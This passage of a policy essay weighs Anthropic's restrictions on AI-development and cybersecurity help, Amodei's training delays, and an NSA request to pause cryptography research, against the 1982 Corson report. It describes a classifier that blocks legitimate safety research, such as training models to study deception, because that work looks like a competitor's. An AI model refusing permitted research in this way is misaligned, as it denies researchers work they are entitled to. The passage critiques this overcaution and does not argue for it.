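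Anthropic can fairly respond that its filter on AI development does not block most of this work. Anthropic does not list interpretability among its examples of restricted work, and Fable rarely refused short requests for safety-related code. Zou and his colleagues developed their attacks using open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. The filter probably does little harm to research of this kind.

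The loss is greater for safety research that involves training large models. Suppose a university group suspects that a common way of filtering training data makes models more deceptive. To test this, the group has to train two large models that differ only in their data. The software it needs looks the same as a competitor's, so the classifier can't reliably identify the work as safety research.

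Anthropic sees extra time to study models before they become very dangerous as one benefit of slower development. That time is less useful if most of the people who could use it cannot access the models or get help building comparable ones.

### Anthropic as judge

The filter on AI development requires the most trust in Anthropic, because the company assesses an uncertain risk, decides which requests create it, and benefits commercially from blocking them. Its record in making such judgments is mixed. The cybersecurity restrictions require the least trust, because other people can check many of the company's claims.

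In February, Anthropic dropped an important commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is plausible, but a company can use it to excuse itself from almost any burdensome promise that its competitors have not made.

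Anthropic also changed how it defines the higher threshold for biological weapons. Under the February definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The June definition requires that the model be able to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not, although it also wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might well have crossed the February threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the newer definition leaves out other ways a model could help. The change made little difference to Fable's users, because Anthropic added the new biology filter anyway.

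In the February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this rating, though it does not find that the risk was high. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and advised readers to rely on its review of the original version.

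Some evidence also favours Anthropic. It reversed the hidden safeguard within two days, let METR's staff examine its internal data, and disclosed the gap in its weapons filters itself. In the same August report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A company concerned only with its image would probably have left out some of this. This record is a reason to take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but a company that reports its mistakes honestly can still be a poor judge of restrictions on its competitors.

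### Amodei's delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) described what Anthropic was already doing.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

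Anthropic has also moved technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already switched and more than 100 others were following, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay in training and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay,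 and adds that the estimate is probably slightly too low. Both assessments can be right, because six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the first dangerous model arrives.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that it would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result is not independent confirmation.

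The wait is a small version of Howard's rule, since a leading company briefly gives up its best model for frontier research. But Anthropic's staff get much better terms than outside researchers. If Anthropic finishes a model on 1 March, its staff can use it for safety research at once and for capabilities research from 15 March. Outside researchers have to wait until Anthropic resumes general releases, which has no set date. Even then, the filter on frontier development will probably still apply to them. The pause in general releases may well reduce misuse, but it also increases the advantage of Anthropic's researchers.

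Some critics found the measures much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training several models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

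On 18 November, less than two weeks before the second essay, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included safety researchers who want much slower development and accelerationists who want it faster. This range shows how widely people distrust the company, but the signatories would probably disagree about which restrictions to lift. The statement appeared before Amodei announced the delays, so it is not a judgement of them.

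Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The government could block dangerous models through a defined process designed to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a law would partly answer the concern about trust, because Anthropic would no longer be the only judge of its own restrictions, but it would leave open how much to trust the government.

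### The Corson report and the NSA's request

American scientists and officials had a similar argument about secrecy in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was using open American research to improve its weapons. In August 1982 scientists withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. The National Academy of Sciences had set up a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem.

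The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared that autumn. It concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology with military uses, but very little of it from universities or open scientific communication. The panel thought the United States would be safer staying ahead through research than trying to keep its science secret.

It therefore recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short time from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be a dual-use technology involving production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls.

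The last condition is the hardest for restrictions on AI to meet. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that trail the best American ones by a few months, so the United States is not the only source of help with AI research. The filter on frontier development would be hard to justify for universities by the panel's standard. The comparison has limits, because the panel considered government controls on what scientists could share, while Anthropic is deciding what service to sell. A language model can also do some of the research itself, unlike a scientific paper.

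A request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, is closer to what the panel had in mind. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report of 3 December 2026. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA. Two days after the report, the companies made their joint statement about the weaknesses they had found, but they did not announce a pause.

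The NSA has disputed that it is slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to a "secret regulatory regime". There is too little public evidence to determine exactly what the NSA asked for or whether the companies agreed.

If the report is accurate, the requested pause is easier to justify than most restrictions on AI. A working attack on common cryptography would help a hostile state immediately, and the two companies may be the only ones outside government to have found these weaknesses. But mathematicians elsewhere may soon find them too, since they can use other strong models. A pause would also leave fewer people looking for other weaknesses that need repair.

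The NSA has tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system under which researchers would send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but could not compel them. Corson's panel examined this arrangement, and outsiders could debate it because its terms were public. The reported request goes further because it concerns whether the research happens at all, and the agency made it in private. The NSA could keep the attacks secret and still publish which kinds of research it wants to limit, for how long, and how a researcher who disagrees can appeal.
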